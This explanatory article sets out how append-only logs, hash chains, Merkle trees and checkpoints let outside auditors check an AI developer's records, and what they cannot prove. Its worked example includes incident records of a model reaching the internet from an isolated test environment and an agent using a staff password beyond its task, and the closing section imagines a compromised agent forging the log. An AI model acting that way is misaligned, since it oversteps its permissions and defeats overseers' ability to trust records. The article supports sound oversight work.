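# What outside auditors can verify from an AI developer's append-only logs

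## What is an append-only log, and why would an auditor of an AI developer want one?

An append-only log is a sequence of records to which a writer may add new entries at the end but may not change, remove or reorder existing ones. Bookkeepers followed the same rule on paper. A clerk who found a wrong sum left it in place and entered a correction further down. In computing, the term usually also implies cryptography that lets other people detect when the writer has broken the rule. Engineers call such a log tamper-evident, or transparent.

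The best-known logs of this kind hold website certificates, the files by which a site proves its identity to a browser. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes how they work. Certificate authorities add each new certificate to a public log, and website owners watch the log for certificates they didn't request. The logs let the people harmed by a bad certificate find out about it, though they don't stop anyone from issuing one. Laurie and colleagues add that the same mechanism could be used to log any kind of data.

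An outsider may want to know which models an AI developer trained last month, how many chips it used, and whether anything went wrong. The developer writes and stores the records that hold the answers, and it could edit them before anyone else looks. This problem is pressing in late 2026 because six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Such auditors depend on the developers' own records. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report.

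A longer or more detailed log does not help an outsider who doubts the developer. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post by the maker of a record-checking tool on a European Commission discussion site, puts the outsider's question as "can I believe this one without believing you". Several people have proposed append-only logs as part of the answer for AI. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single tamper-evident ledger covering a language model's fine-tuning (further training that adapts it to a task), deployment and monitoring. The paper includes a Python prototype but leaves to future field studies whether auditors would use such a ledger and whether it would change how developers behave.

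*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an unfinished proposal for an Internet standard, describes a situation closer to an AI developer's, in which the party that produces the records also runs the log and keeps its contents private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to share publicly, so the only readers of a developer's log may be a handful of auditors.

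### An example log

Suppose a developer owns 1,000 AI chips and logs the start of each training run, each week's total chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour), and any incident. By the end of Sunday 22 November 2026, the log holds eight records, numbered 0 to 7.

| No. | Date | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 November | Training run A starts on 600 chips |
| 1 | 8 November | Chip-hours used, 2–8 November: 100,800 |
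| 2 | 9 November | Training run B starts on 300 chips |
| 3 | 12 November | Incident report: a model under test reached the public internet from a test environment that should have had no connection |
| 4 | 15 November | Chip-hours used, 9–15 November: 151,200 |
| 5 | 16 November | Training run C starts on 100 chips |
| 6 | 19 November | Incident report: an AI agent used a staff member's password to open a database outside its task |
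| 7 | 22 November | Chip-hours used, 16–22 November: 168,000 |

The developer and its records are invented, but the first incident is based on real ones. OpenAI has described a cybersecurity test that an outside partner, Irregular, meant to run in isolation, but a misconfigured environment let the models reach the public internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models left evaluation environments in the same way and then entered other organisations' systems without authorization.

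A reader can already use arithmetic to check the eight records against one another. Each run begins at midnight on a Monday and continues beyond 22 November. A week has 168 hours, so 600 chips running continuously use 100,800 chip-hours, the total in record 1. Run B raises the number of busy chips to 900 and the weekly total to 151,200. With run C, all 1,000 chips are busy, and 168,000 chip-hours is the most they can deliver in a week. The figures agree with one another, but a developer could also have invented figures that agree.

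### From records to checkpoints

In this example the developer is the writer, the only party that can add records. A reader is anyone who can read the log but cannot add to it or change it, such as an auditor from an outside firm or a government office that receives the same file. A record is one entry, such as the incident report of 12 November. The log is append-only if the next entry becomes record 8 and records 0 to 7 stay unchanged. If the developer finds that the total in record 4 was wrong, it gives the right figure in a new record and does not edit record 4.

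The log is stored on the developer's own disks, so nothing physically prevents the developer from overwriting it. Cryptography instead provides ways to detect changes, most of which rely on hashes.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. A hash function turns a message of any length into a string of fixed length. The same message always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly find two different messages that give the same one. Under SHA-256, a common hash function with a 256-bit output, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Hash functions don't stay secure forever. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), which explains how append-only logs work, notes that SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995 but that researchers had broken it by 2017. It expects SHA-256 to be broken eventually too.

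A published hash commits its author to the data it was computed from, so the author can no longer pass off different data as the original. Suppose record 3 is based on a forty-page investigation report. On 12 November the developer gives the auditor only the report's hash, and in January it hands over the report. The auditor hashes the report and compares the result with the hash from November. If anyone has softened a sentence in the meantime, the two hashes will differ.

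A digital signature shows who endorsed a piece of data. The signer creates signatures with a secret key and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check them. If the developer signs record 3, the auditor can show it to a court or regulator as the developer's own statement, and the developer can deny signing it only by saying that someone stole the secret key.

Signing every record is not enough, because each signature covers only one record. The developer could delete record 3 together with its signature, and the other seven would still pass every check. It could also write a new record today, backdate it and sign it. Mih writes that an outsider given a set of signed records "cannot distinguish an honest archive from a curated one".

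A checkpoint deals with this by covering the whole log at once. It is a statement, signed by the log's writer, that gives the number of records in the log and a single hash that depends on all of them. The writer normally computes this hash with a Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one. The documentation for one log-keeping program on pkg.go.dev, a site for Go software, shows a sample checkpoint with three lines before any signature: the name of the log, the number of records and the hash. For the example log on 22 November, the number would be 8. An auditor who keeps that checkpoint has a commitment to all eight records. If the developer later drops record 3 or changes a digit in record 4, the log's hash will no longer match the one the developer signed.

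All this depends on the developer sending the checkpoint to someone outside the company, since it could replace a checkpoint it kept to itself along with the records. The date it sends the checkpoint also matters. If the developer wrote all eight records in one sitting on 30 November and sent out its first checkpoint that night, every later check would succeed, and no reader could tell from the log that the developer had spent the month deciding what to include. For this reason, Mih recommends appending each entry as soon as the record it refers to exists, instead of adding entries in a batch at the end of a period.

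(AI engineers use the word "checkpoint" for something else, a saved copy of a model. The "model checkpoints" that OpenAI will show to outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, are of that sort and have nothing to do with logs.)

### Four questions about a log

Someone who asks whether a log is trustworthy may be asking any of four questions. These are easy to confuse, and a method that answers one may be useless for another.

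The developer could show different records to different readers. For example, it could send the auditor all eight records but send a regulator only seven. It would leave out record 3, renumber the later ones and sign a valid checkpoint for the shorter list. Neither the auditor nor the regulator would find anything odd in its own copy. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving certificate log can do this to its users, and they conclude that, without some further mechanism, people have to treat the log as a trusted party.

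An auditor may want to know whether past records have changed. Suppose that in December the developer rewrites record 4, so that the total for the week falls from 151,200 chip-hours to 134,400, as if only 800 chips had been busy. An auditor who kept the checkpoint of 22 November can detect the change, but an auditor who arrives in December with no earlier records can't detect it alone.

Both questions concern the log. Readers can answer them with copies of the records, old checkpoints and some computation, without knowing anything about chips or AI models.

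The log may be incomplete. The developer might have rented another 500 chips, trained a fourth model on them and recorded none of it. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* begins by noting that a log's owner may be tempted to leave something out, or to enter it and remove it later. Hashes expose the removal of a record that some reader has already seen, but they can't reveal that an event was never recorded. The post on *Article 12* suggests sequence numbers, so that a reader who finds numbers 0 and 2 knows that number 1 is absent. That helps when somebody has withheld a numbered record. The unlogged training run never received a number, so the log's numbers run from 0 to 7 with no gap.

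"Completeness" can mean two things here. Mih lists it among the things that a log with independent witnesses can establish, meaning that the stretch of the log shown to a reader has no gaps. An auditor usually cares about a wider sense, in which every event that belonged in the log is there. The same document says that the log cannot show that the producer appended every record it created, or that it keeps no second log. Certificate logs are easier to keep complete in this wider sense because browsers can refuse unlogged certificates, which then lose their value, but a training run works just as well unlogged.

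An auditor's checks on the log can't show whether a record is true. Record 3 describes a model that reached the internet. Suppose the model also broke into another company's server, and the developer left that out. The record's hash would still be valid, and the auditor's checks would pass as long as the record stayed in place. Mih makes the same point about witnesses, who can confirm that a record still has its place in the log but can't confirm anything about its content.

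An omission or falsehood is a mismatch between the log and what happened, so evidence of it has to come from outside the log. Mih suggests confirmation from another party to the event. For the test that OpenAI described, an auditor could ask Irregular, which ran it. In Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents get an auditor no further than none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". That probably undervalues documents, since an interviewer with a dated list of incidents can ask better questions than one without. But his complaint still applies to a log, however well kept, because a log is a set of documents.

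In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The assessment drew on employee interviews and on internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes. If Anthropic had kept its compute figures in an append-only log and given METR a checkpoint every week, METR could have shown that a figure from August was unchanged in October, and a second auditor could have confirmed that it saw the same figures as METR. Neither could have learned from the log whether the figures covered every chip or were correct when Anthropic first recorded them.

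An auditor still has good reason to want the log. Once outsiders have its checkpoints, the developer cannot secretly correct a false record the week before an inspection, as it could in ordinary storage. If an electricity bill or a former employee contradicts record 4 two years later, the auditor can prove what the developer claimed in November 2026.

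## How does a file with one writer give many readers consistent records?

An honest developer can still give readers a bad copy of a log if its machine loses power halfway through writing a record, or if an auditor opens the file while it is changing. Database engineers have long dealt with both problems, and the remedy takes only a few steps when a file has one writer.

### Adding record 6

On 19 November the example log holds records 0 to 5, and the developer's logging program is about to add record 6, the report about the AI agent and the staff member's password. The program adds the record in three steps, and their order matters.

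1. It writes the record at the end of the file, together with the record's length and a checksum. A checksum is a number computed from the data. A reader who repeats the computation and gets a different number knows that something has damaged the record.
2. It forces the record to disk. An ordinary write only hands data to the operating system, which keeps them in memory for a while, and memory loses its contents when the power fails. A separate command makes the program wait until the storage device has the data.
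3. It moves a marker that tells readers how far they may read, from six records to seven.

| Power fails | On disk afterwards | What readers get |
|---|---|---|
| During step 1 | Records 0–5, perhaps with part of record 6 | Six records |
| During step 2 | Records 0–5, with all, part or none of record 6 | Six records, or seven if the program restarts and finds record 6 whole |
| Between steps 2 and 3 | Records 0–6, with the marker still at six | Six records until the program restarts and moves the marker |
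| After step 3 | Records 0–6 | Seven records |

If the program moved the marker before forcing the record to disk, a power failure could make an honest developer look guilty of tampering. An auditor might copy record 6, an incident report, from the machine's memory a second before the power failed. Because the record never reached the disk, the program would restart with six records and add the weekly total of 22 November as the new record 6, so the log wouldn't contain the report the auditor had copied.

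Programs keep the marker in different forms. *Building data stores*, a programmer's post about append-only files, describes a program that searches backwards from the end of the file for the last completed entry, skipping any garbage left by a crash. In SQLite, a widely used database, each reader notes the position of the last complete entry when it starts reading. It ignores everything after that "end mark" until it has finished, even if the writer adds more.

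### How a reader recognises half a record

The log format of LevelDB, an open-source database library, has no separate marker showing where the complete records end. A reader continues until it finds no more complete records, so the format has to make incomplete ones detectable. Weights & Biases, a tool for tracking AI training runs, stores each run's records in a LevelDB log, according to Farrugia-Roberts, who wrote a program to extract them.

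LevelDB puts a seven-byte header in front of each record's data: four bytes for the checksum, two for the length and one for the type. If record 6 has 200 bytes of data, it takes up 207 bytes in the file. If the power fails after 120 of them are written, the header gives a length of 200, but only 113 bytes follow it. LevelDB's reading code, *log_reader.cc* (2011), handles this as a crash in the middle of a write. It treats the incomplete record as the end of the file and doesn't report an error. It does the same if the file stops partway through a header.

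The length can also be right and the data wrong, for instance if the disk has damaged a few bytes, and then the checksum doesn't match. After a mismatch, the reader can't rely on the length to find the next record, because the same damage may have changed it. LevelDB solves this by dividing the file into blocks of 32 KB (32,768 bytes). When a checksum fails, the reader drops the rest of the block and starts again at the next one.

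A record too long for the space left in a block continues in the next, and the type byte marks each piece as the first, a middle or the last. A record that fits in one piece has the type "full". LevelDB's documentation gives the example of records A, B and C, which are 1,000, 97,270 and 8,000 bytes long. A goes into the first block. B is split into three pieces, with 31,754 bytes of data filling the rest of the first block, 32,761 filling the second, and 32,755 filling nearly all of the third. The six bytes left in the third block are too few for a header, so the writer leaves them empty and starts C in the fourth.

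Skipping a damaged block makes sense when a database should recover as much data as possible. *Stuff your logs!* (Khuong, 2021) takes this further with a format in which damage destroys only the records it touches and, at most, their immediate neighbours. Skipping damage is risky for an auditor, because the reader program may present records 0 to 3 and 6 to 7 as if they were the complete log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a stricter prototype for recording an AI system's decisions. When it restarts, the program removes an incomplete record at the very end of a log but will not open a log with damage anywhere else. It also checks that the record numbers run from 0 upwards without a gap. An auditor's program would only need to skip the damage and list the missing numbers, provided the records are numbered.

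### Six records and eight records

Suppose an auditor copied the example log on 17 November and got records 0 to 5, and a regulator copied it on the evening of 22 November and got records 0 to 7. The auditor's six records are the same as the regulator's first six. Prefix consistency means that if one copy has *m* records and another has *n*, with *m* ≤ *n*, then record *i* is the same in both for every *i* from 0 to *m* − 1.

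A copy can be prefix-consistent and still be out of date. The auditor's copy contains one incident and the regulator's contains two. If the auditor reported on 23 November that the developer had logged one incident, that count would have been correct when the log had six records but would now be out of date. Any finding from a log should therefore include the number of records it is based on.

A gap in the middle of the log does more harm than a missing end. Suppose a reader has record 7 but not record 5, which records the start of run C. Record 7 lists 168,000 chip-hours for the week, but the two runs the reader knows about, A and B, occupy 900 chips and account for only 151,200. The reader would suspect the developer of hiding the use of the other 16,800 chip-hours, which went to run C.

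Even experienced programmers leave such holes by accident. *Verifying crash-recovery with lost buffered writes* (2022) describes how the makers of RocksDB, a database descended from LevelDB, tested for them. They recorded every write in a separate trace, simulated a crash, and checked that the recovered data matched the trace up to some point. The faults they found included a hole that a system crash could leave without the database detecting it.

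Programs that share a file normally use locks, which make one program wait while another is busy. A log with one writer doesn't need them, because the writer touches only the part of the file after the marker and readers look only at the part before it. If there were two writers, both could find six records in the file and both write a record 6. Operating systems can put appends from several programs one after another, as Khuong points out, but a program still has to number the records. A large developer has thousands of machines that produce events, and the simplest arrangement is for all of them to send their events to one logging program.

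The logging program needs one lock, to keep out a second copy of itself. Beshane's prototype takes an exclusive lease on the log's folder when it starts. A second writer would add a small risk of corruption. In March 2026, one of SQLite's developers found a bug, probably present since 2010, that could in rare cases corrupt a database, but only when two or more connections to the same file were writing or tidying up the database's log at the same instant.

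### HDF5's single-writer/multiple-reader mode

HDF5 is a file format for large scientific datasets. An HDF5 file contains indexes that point to other parts of the file, so it is harder to read while being written than a plain sequence of records. The HDF Group's *HDF5 Single-Writer/Multiple-Reader Feature Design and Semantics* (2013) explains how one program can add data while others read the file, without the programs exchanging messages.

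Suppose the developer keeps its weekly chip-hours in an HDF5 table. To add a week, the HDF5 library has to write the new figures, an index entry that points to them, and the table's new size. It makes these changes in memory first and copies them to the file later, which is called flushing. If the index entry reached the file before the figures, a reader could follow it to a place where the figures hadn't been written yet, and would read garbage or crash. The library therefore flushes whatever an entry points to before the entry itself. The marker in the three steps above follows the same rule, but an HDF5 file has many pointers, and the library has to apply the rule to each.

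The order in which the library writes data helps only if the operating system and the disk preserve it. Each write must also arrive whole, but Linux guarantees this only for one page of memory at a time, so a reader may catch an index entry that is partly old and partly new. To detect this, the library stores a checksum with each piece of index data and rereads the piece if the checksum fails. *RFC* (Choi, 2013), a request for comments on the design, sets the default limit at 100 attempts, after which the read fails. In The HDF Group's tests, readers usually got consistent data within 20 attempts, but some runs took longer, and Choi chose 100 as a conservative figure. Because the limit is based on these tests, a slower or busier system could exceed it.

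All this protects only the index data. Choi, Fortner and colleagues (2022), in *RFC*, a later request for comments, warn that no version of the mode guarantees that the figures themselves have reached the file. An auditor's program might detect a new week in the table but find a zero where the total should be. The existing mode also sets no upper limit on the time between a write and its appearance to readers. Readers get no notice of new data, so they have to keep checking whether the table has grown.

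An HDF5 file in this mode isn't append-only either. According to the HDF Group's *Introduction to Single-Writer/Multiple-Reader (SWMR)*, the writer can modify existing data as well as add to them, but can't write variable-length data. Incident reports would have to go into fixed-size fields or another file.

The HDF Group's *HDF5 Single-writer/Multiple-reader User's Guide* (2016) excludes network file systems, such as NFS and Windows file shares, which let a computer open a file on another machine as if it were on its own disk. These systems may not preserve the order of writes, so a reader can see an index entry before the data it points to. SQLite's write-ahead log, the file to which it appends changes, doesn't work on a network file system either, because its readers share a small index in memory and so must all run on the same machine.

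A user who tried the HDF5 mode on NFS anyway reported in *Problems with HDF5 and SWMR on NFS mounted network disk* that the writing program froze for 10 to 15 seconds when a reading program on the same computer opened the file, though the file was not damaged. The HDF Group has designed a successor that might work on NFS and would limit the delay, but Pourmal and Breitenfeld (2025) still listed it as a prototype in *Revisiting HDF5 SWMR and file versioning features*.

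When an auditor in another city needs to read a log that is still growing, it is safer for the logging program to send complete records than for the developer to share the log's folder over the network. The auditor's program checks the records and adds them to a file on the auditor's own machine. If it has records 0 to 5, it next requests everything from record 6 onwards. If the connection breaks in the middle of a record, the program discards the fragment, as it would after a crash, and repeats the request from that record.

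### The gap between an action and its record

A developer that logs individual AI actions, rather than weekly totals, has to choose between faster actions and records that survive a crash. Suppose it wants a record each time an AI agent opens a database. If the agent may go ahead while the record is still in memory, a power failure can leave no record of who opened the database. If the agent has to wait until the record is on disk, every action takes longer. Beshane argues that no queue or cryptographic proof removes this choice, because a program can't guarantee that a record will survive a crash until it has saved the record somewhere that survives crashes.

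Beshane's prototype checks each request to an AI system against a policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. The operator can choose a buffered mode, which may return the receipt while the record is still in memory, or one of two modes that force the record to disk first. The receipt shows which mode was used. Anyone who keeps the receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record.

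Beshane measured how much forcing a write for every record slowed the program on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four worker threads. Buffered records took a median of 0.14 milliseconds, and the program handled about 27,200 requests a second. With forced writes, the median rose to 16 milliseconds and the rate fell to about 242 a second. The rate stayed near 243 a second with one, four or eight workers, because the program adds records one at a time to keep them in order. The median wait grew from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight.

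These figures come from one small prototype on one computer, where forced writes cut the rate by a factor of about 112. Dean and Ghemawat write in *Leveldb*, the manual for the LevelDB library, that unforced writes are often more than a thousand times as fast as forced ones. For the example log, with eight records in three weeks, the delay is trivial and the developer has no good reason to skip the forced write. The delay matters more for a log of every action by thousands of agents. Dean and Ghemawat suggest grouping many changes into one forced write, which spreads the delay across them, but each action then has to wait for the group or go ahead without a durable record.

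AI training software often favours speed. W&B's *How does wandb stream logs and writes to disk?* explains that Weights & Biases queues events in memory and writes them to disk in the background. This suits a researcher watching a training curve, who loses little if the last few points disappear, but an auditor relying on the same file would want to know how much a crash can erase.

A forced write doesn't help if the disk fails and the developer restores an old backup. A backup from 17 November would contain six valid records. These would exactly match the first six of the regulator's eight, so a test for prefix consistency would pass. Readers also need to check that the log never gets shorter.

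### Reading without write access

The simplest way to give an auditor read-only access is through file permissions. The developer creates an account for the auditor that can read the log but not change it. With some software, this isn't enough. Until a release in January 2018, SQLite required write access even to read a database that used its write-ahead log. In HDF5's single-writer/multiple-reader mode, a reader who opens the file before the writer does locks the writer out, so an auditor with read-only access could still stop the developer's logging.

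Permissions don't restrain the developer's administrators, who set them and can override them. Suppose an administrator wants the log to show less computing in the week of 9 November. The administrator changes run B from 300 chips to 200 in record 2, the weekly total from 151,200 to 134,400 in record 4, and run C from 100 chips to 200 in record 5. Each new number has as many digits as the old one, so no record changes position in the file. The administrator then recomputes the three checksums, which anyone can do because it requires no secret. A reader who first opens the file the next day finds eight complete records with valid checksums and chip-hours that add up.

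Beshane acknowledges that checksums can't stop a privileged operator from rewriting whole records. The prototype's signatures help only if that operator can't get the signing key, and its guarantees don't cover an administrator who replaces the code, keys, logs and checking software together.

Write-once storage is meant to prevent anyone from changing what has been recorded. A write-once optical disc does so physically, since the drive can't restore a spot it has already burned. Other products use ordinary disks and enforce the rule in software for a set period, so their protection depends on who controls the software and the disks. An outside company is a better keeper of either kind than the developer's own IT department, because even with a physical disc, an administrator could burn an altered log onto a second disc and give that one to the auditor.

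The administrators cannot alter a copy on the auditor's own machine. The auditor who saved six records on 17 November can compare them with the first six in the developer's file today, and would find that records 2, 4 and 5 had changed. This works with plain files and no cryptography, but the auditor has to store every record in full. A hash would allow the same comparison with a few dozen bytes.

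## How can a reader tell that past records have not been changed?

An auditor who has saved a hash of the log can check the log without keeping a full copy. The amount of data the check requires depends on how the developer combined the records into that hash. The simplest method is a hash chain.

### A hash chain

In a hash chain, each new hash covers the latest record and the hash before it. If Xᵢ is record *i* and H is a hash function, then

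Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

where ‖ means that the second string follows directly after the first. Record 0 has no earlier hash, so an agreed starting value takes its place. The developer stores C₀ with record 0, C₁ with record 1, and so on. C₇ depends on all eight records, because it depends on record 7 and C₆, which depends on record 6 and C₅, and so on back to the start. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording what AI agents do, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes in this way to time-stamp documents.

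Suppose that on 25 November someone at the developer edits record 3 to say that the model only "tried to reach" the public internet. The new text gives a different C₃, so if the editor leaves the stored hashes alone, a reader who recomputes the chain finds that record 3 doesn't match its hash. If the editor replaces C₃ too, record 4 doesn't match its hash, because the developer computed the stored C₄ from the old C₃. The chain is consistent again only when the editor has replaced all five hashes from C₃ to C₇.

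Recomputing five hashes takes a fraction of a millisecond and requires no secret. A developer who holds the only copy of the log can therefore edit any record, recompute the hashes from that point on, and present a version that passes every check. Signatures don't prevent this, since the developer also holds the signing key.

An auditor who holds one of the old hashes may be able to detect the edit. If the developer sent C₇ to the auditor on 22 November, the auditor can recompute the chain from the edited records and will get a value different from C₇. An auditor whose latest hash is C₂, from 9 November, can't detect the edit, because C₂ doesn't depend on record 3. A hash held outside the company can therefore expose changes only to the records that existed when it was computed.

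In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) insist that a log with an untrusted writer is tamper-evident only if outsiders audit it. A writer who knows that nobody will check a particular hash can alter, undetected, any records that only that hash covers. People other than auditors can also hold the hashes. For example, Crosby and Wallach mention publishing the latest hash in a newspaper, where the writer can't retract it. None of these measures reveals an event that the developer never logged because, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out, the omission leaves every hash unchanged.

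### What a chain costs

Nakrani (2026) measured how much time chaining adds to logging in AuditWeave, a small Python library that records details of AI-assisted work, such as the documents a model retrieved, the answer it gave and a person's approval of the result. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds needed to add the same kind of data to an ordinary list in memory. At that speed, one processor core could still record about 44,600 events a second, and a step such as generating an answer typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Hashing also takes much less time than the forced writes that Beshane measured, which took milliseconds.

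Nakrani also edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an event in each of 2,000 freshly built logs, and the library's checking routine flagged every one. These trials confirm that the program works as designed against someone who changes an event and leaves the later hashes alone, but they don't test a developer who recomputes the chain. Checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds, and because checking means recomputing every hash, forging the whole chain would take about as long. Nakrani acknowledges that whoever controls the storage could forge the chain, and leaves to future work remedies such as sending the latest hash to an independent time-stamping service.

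The bigger drawback of a chain is how much data auditors need. To check record 3 against C₇, an auditor needs C₂ and every record from 3 to 7. This is easy with eight records, but Crosby and Wallach calculate that in a log of 80 million events, checking one event chosen at random would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB of data. Every auditor also has to receive every event eventually, so chains suit small logs, or auditors who want the full contents anyway.

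### A Merkle tree over the eight records

A Merkle tree combines the same records in pairs. The developer first hashes each of the eight records separately. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which gives four new hashes, and repeats the step until one is left. If h(3) is the hash of record 3 and h(2–3) is the hash that covers records 2 and 3, the tree looks like this:

```
                       h(0–7)
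               /                   \
          h(0–3)                   h(4–7)
         /      \                 /      \
    h(0–1)      h(2–3)       h(4–5)      h(6–7)
    /    \      /    \       /    \      /    \
 h(0)   h(1) h(2)   h(3)  h(4)   h(5) h(6)   h(7)
```

The checkpoint of 22 November contains the top hash, h(0–7), and the number of records, 8. Editing any record changes its hash and every hash on the path from it to the top. For example, an edit to record 3 would change h(3), h(2–3), h(0–3) and h(0–7), and leave the other eleven hashes unchanged.

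In practical designs, the developer puts one fixed byte in front of a record before hashing it, and a different one in front of a pair of hashes. Without these bytes, a dishonest developer could pass off the string made of h(2) and h(3) as a record, because that string would hash to h(2–3).

A Merkle tree on its own protects the log no better than a chain does. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a program that keeps a Merkle tree of AI agents' actions on a personal computer. Zhang concedes that a user with full administrator rights could stop the program, change the stored records and rebuild the tree. To detect this, someone else must hold an earlier top hash, as with a chain. The tree's advantage is that the holder needs very little data to check it.

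### Checking record 3 with three hashes

Suppose the auditor kept only the checkpoint of 22 November and, a year later, asks to see the incident report in record 3. The developer sends the record and an inclusion proof consisting of h(2), h(0–1) and h(4–7). The auditor then works up the tree:

1. Hash the record, which gives h(3).
2. Hash h(2) and h(3) together, which gives h(2–3).
3. Hash h(0–1) and h(2–3) together, which gives h(0–3).
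4. Hash h(0–3) and h(4–7) together, which gives h(0–7).

If the result equals the top hash in the checkpoint, this is the record that the developer committed to in November 2026. The auditor doesn't have to trust the three hashes in the proof, because an altered record would pass only if the developer found different data that gave the same hash at one of the four steps, and nobody can feasibly do that. The order of the hashes also fixes the record's position. In step 2, h(2) comes first, so the record must be number 3, not number 2.

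With SHA-256, each hash has 32 bytes and the proof has 96. The auditor never needs the other seven records.

### Checking that eight records extend six

An inclusion proof concerns one record and one checkpoint. Suppose the auditor also received a checkpoint on 17 November, when the log held six records, and now wants to know whether the 22 November log starts with the same six.

Six records don't fill a tree, so the developer divides them into the largest complete groups, four records and two, and hashes the groups' hashes together. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* gives the general rule, which is to write the number of records as a sum of powers of two, here 4 + 2. If T₆ is the top hash on 17 November and T₈ the top hash on 22 November, then

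T₆ = H(h(0–3) ‖ h(4–5))

T₈ = H(h(0–3) ‖ H(h(4–5) ‖ h(6–7)))

The consistency proof consists of h(0–3), h(4–5) and h(6–7). The auditor recomputes T₆ from the first two hashes and compares it with the older checkpoint, then recomputes T₈ from all three and compares it with the newer one. If both match, the auditor has established, without seeing any records, that records 0 to 5 are the same in both logs, because the same two hashes cover them in both calculations.

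Suppose that on 20 November an administrator lowered the chip-hours for the week of 9 November by changing records 2, 4 and 5 as described earlier. The developer then built the 22 November checkpoint from the altered file, so h(0–3) and h(4–5) have new values. The new values produce the new top hash but not the one the auditor received on 17 November, and the old values produce only the earlier one. The developer therefore cannot send values that produce both top hashes. If it sends nothing, the auditor should treat the missing proof as a failed check.

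The failed proof shows that something in the first six records has changed. It doesn't identify the changed record or recover the old figure, since nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data. To find out what record 4 originally contained, an auditor needs a copy made before the change.

A consistency proof can also succeed when a record no longer exists. The developer could delete the text of record 3, keep h(3), and still produce valid consistency proofs for years. Only a request for the record itself would expose the loss. Auditors should therefore request old records from time to time, which they can choose at random. If 1 record in 100 were missing from a large log, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing record.

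Once a consistency proof succeeds, the auditor can discard the older checkpoint and keep the newer one, because any later log that is consistent with eight records is also consistent with the first six. The auditor's program repeats the check for each new checkpoint and should reject any that covers fewer records than the last. These checks apply only to one auditor's own checkpoints. Witnesses can help establish whether a regulator has received the same ones.

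### Proofs for millions of records

Each time a log doubles in length, the tree gains one level and an inclusion proof gains one hash. A proof needs three hashes for a log of eight records and about 20 for a log of a million, which is 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Zhang's program produced proofs of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries. A consistency proof can be two or three times as long, depending on the design, but it grows in the same way.

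Crosby and Wallach tested a tree of this kind on 80 million events, produced by replaying four million events from their department's servers 20 times. The proof for a randomly chosen event averaged 3,100 bytes, whereas a chain would need 800 MB. The 3,100 bytes included 20 bytes of extra search data for each hash. Consistency proofs ranged from 1,200 to 2,500 bytes for checkpoints between two and two million events apart.

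Their program added 1,750 events a second on one core of a 2009 desktop processor. Signing took 83% of the time, because the program signed a new top hash after every event. They estimated that it could reach about 17,000 events a second by signing one top hash in 16. The program produced 8,600 proofs a second for recent events, but only 32 a second for events scattered through the whole log, because it had to fetch old hashes from disk. An auditor who samples a few hundred old records would still get the proofs within seconds.

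Crosby and Wallach assume that separate clients send events to the log, immediately check that the logger has stored them correctly, and pass the resulting top hashes to auditors. This assumption doesn't hold for an AI developer's log. In the example, the developer produces the events, stores them and decides when to send a checkpoint outside the company. Because nobody outside sees a record as it enters the log, auditors need checkpoints on a fixed timetable. If checkpoints are daily, the developer has at most a day to change a record before a checkpoint covers it.

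### Finding every incident report

An auditor may want all the incident reports in a log and nothing else. Inclusion proofs can show that the reports the developer sends are genuine, but not that it has sent all of them. In Crosby and Wallach's solution, the developer labels each record in the tree as an incident or not, and labels each hash higher up as "incident" if any record below it is one. The hashes cover the labels, so the developer can't change a label later without changing the top hash.

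When the auditor asks for every incident, the developer sends records 3 and 6, together with h(0–1), h(2), h(4–5) and h(7) and their marks. The auditor recomputes the top hash and checks that none of the four hashes carries the "incident" mark. If none does, no other record in the log is marked as an incident. The check relies on the developer having marked each record correctly. If the developer entered an incident as routine maintenance, it would not be on the list, and an auditor would find it only by reading the record.

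The same labels allow a developer to delete old records, for example when a law limits how long it may keep personal data. The developer and its auditors agree in advance which kinds of record must stay. The developer deletes the others but keeps enough hashes to show that each deleted part of the tree contained no records of the protected kinds. In one test, Crosby and Wallach deleted everything except the events from a single server, which made up 1.92% of the log. The remaining file was 2.29% of the original size.

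### Sealing keys that the writer destroys

Someone who breaks into the developer's logging machine could also rewrite the records to hide the intrusion. Suppose the AI agent in record 6 had used the stolen password to take full control of that machine at 14:20. The agent could then have signed a false history with any key it found there.

Forward-secure sealing limits the damage from an exposed key by replacing the key at short intervals. At the end of each interval, the program computes a seal, a short code that depends on the records and the current secret key. It then derives the next key from the current one and destroys the current one. The derivation works in one direction, so someone with the current key can compute later keys but not earlier ones. The verifier keeps the starting key on another machine and can derive all the others from it.

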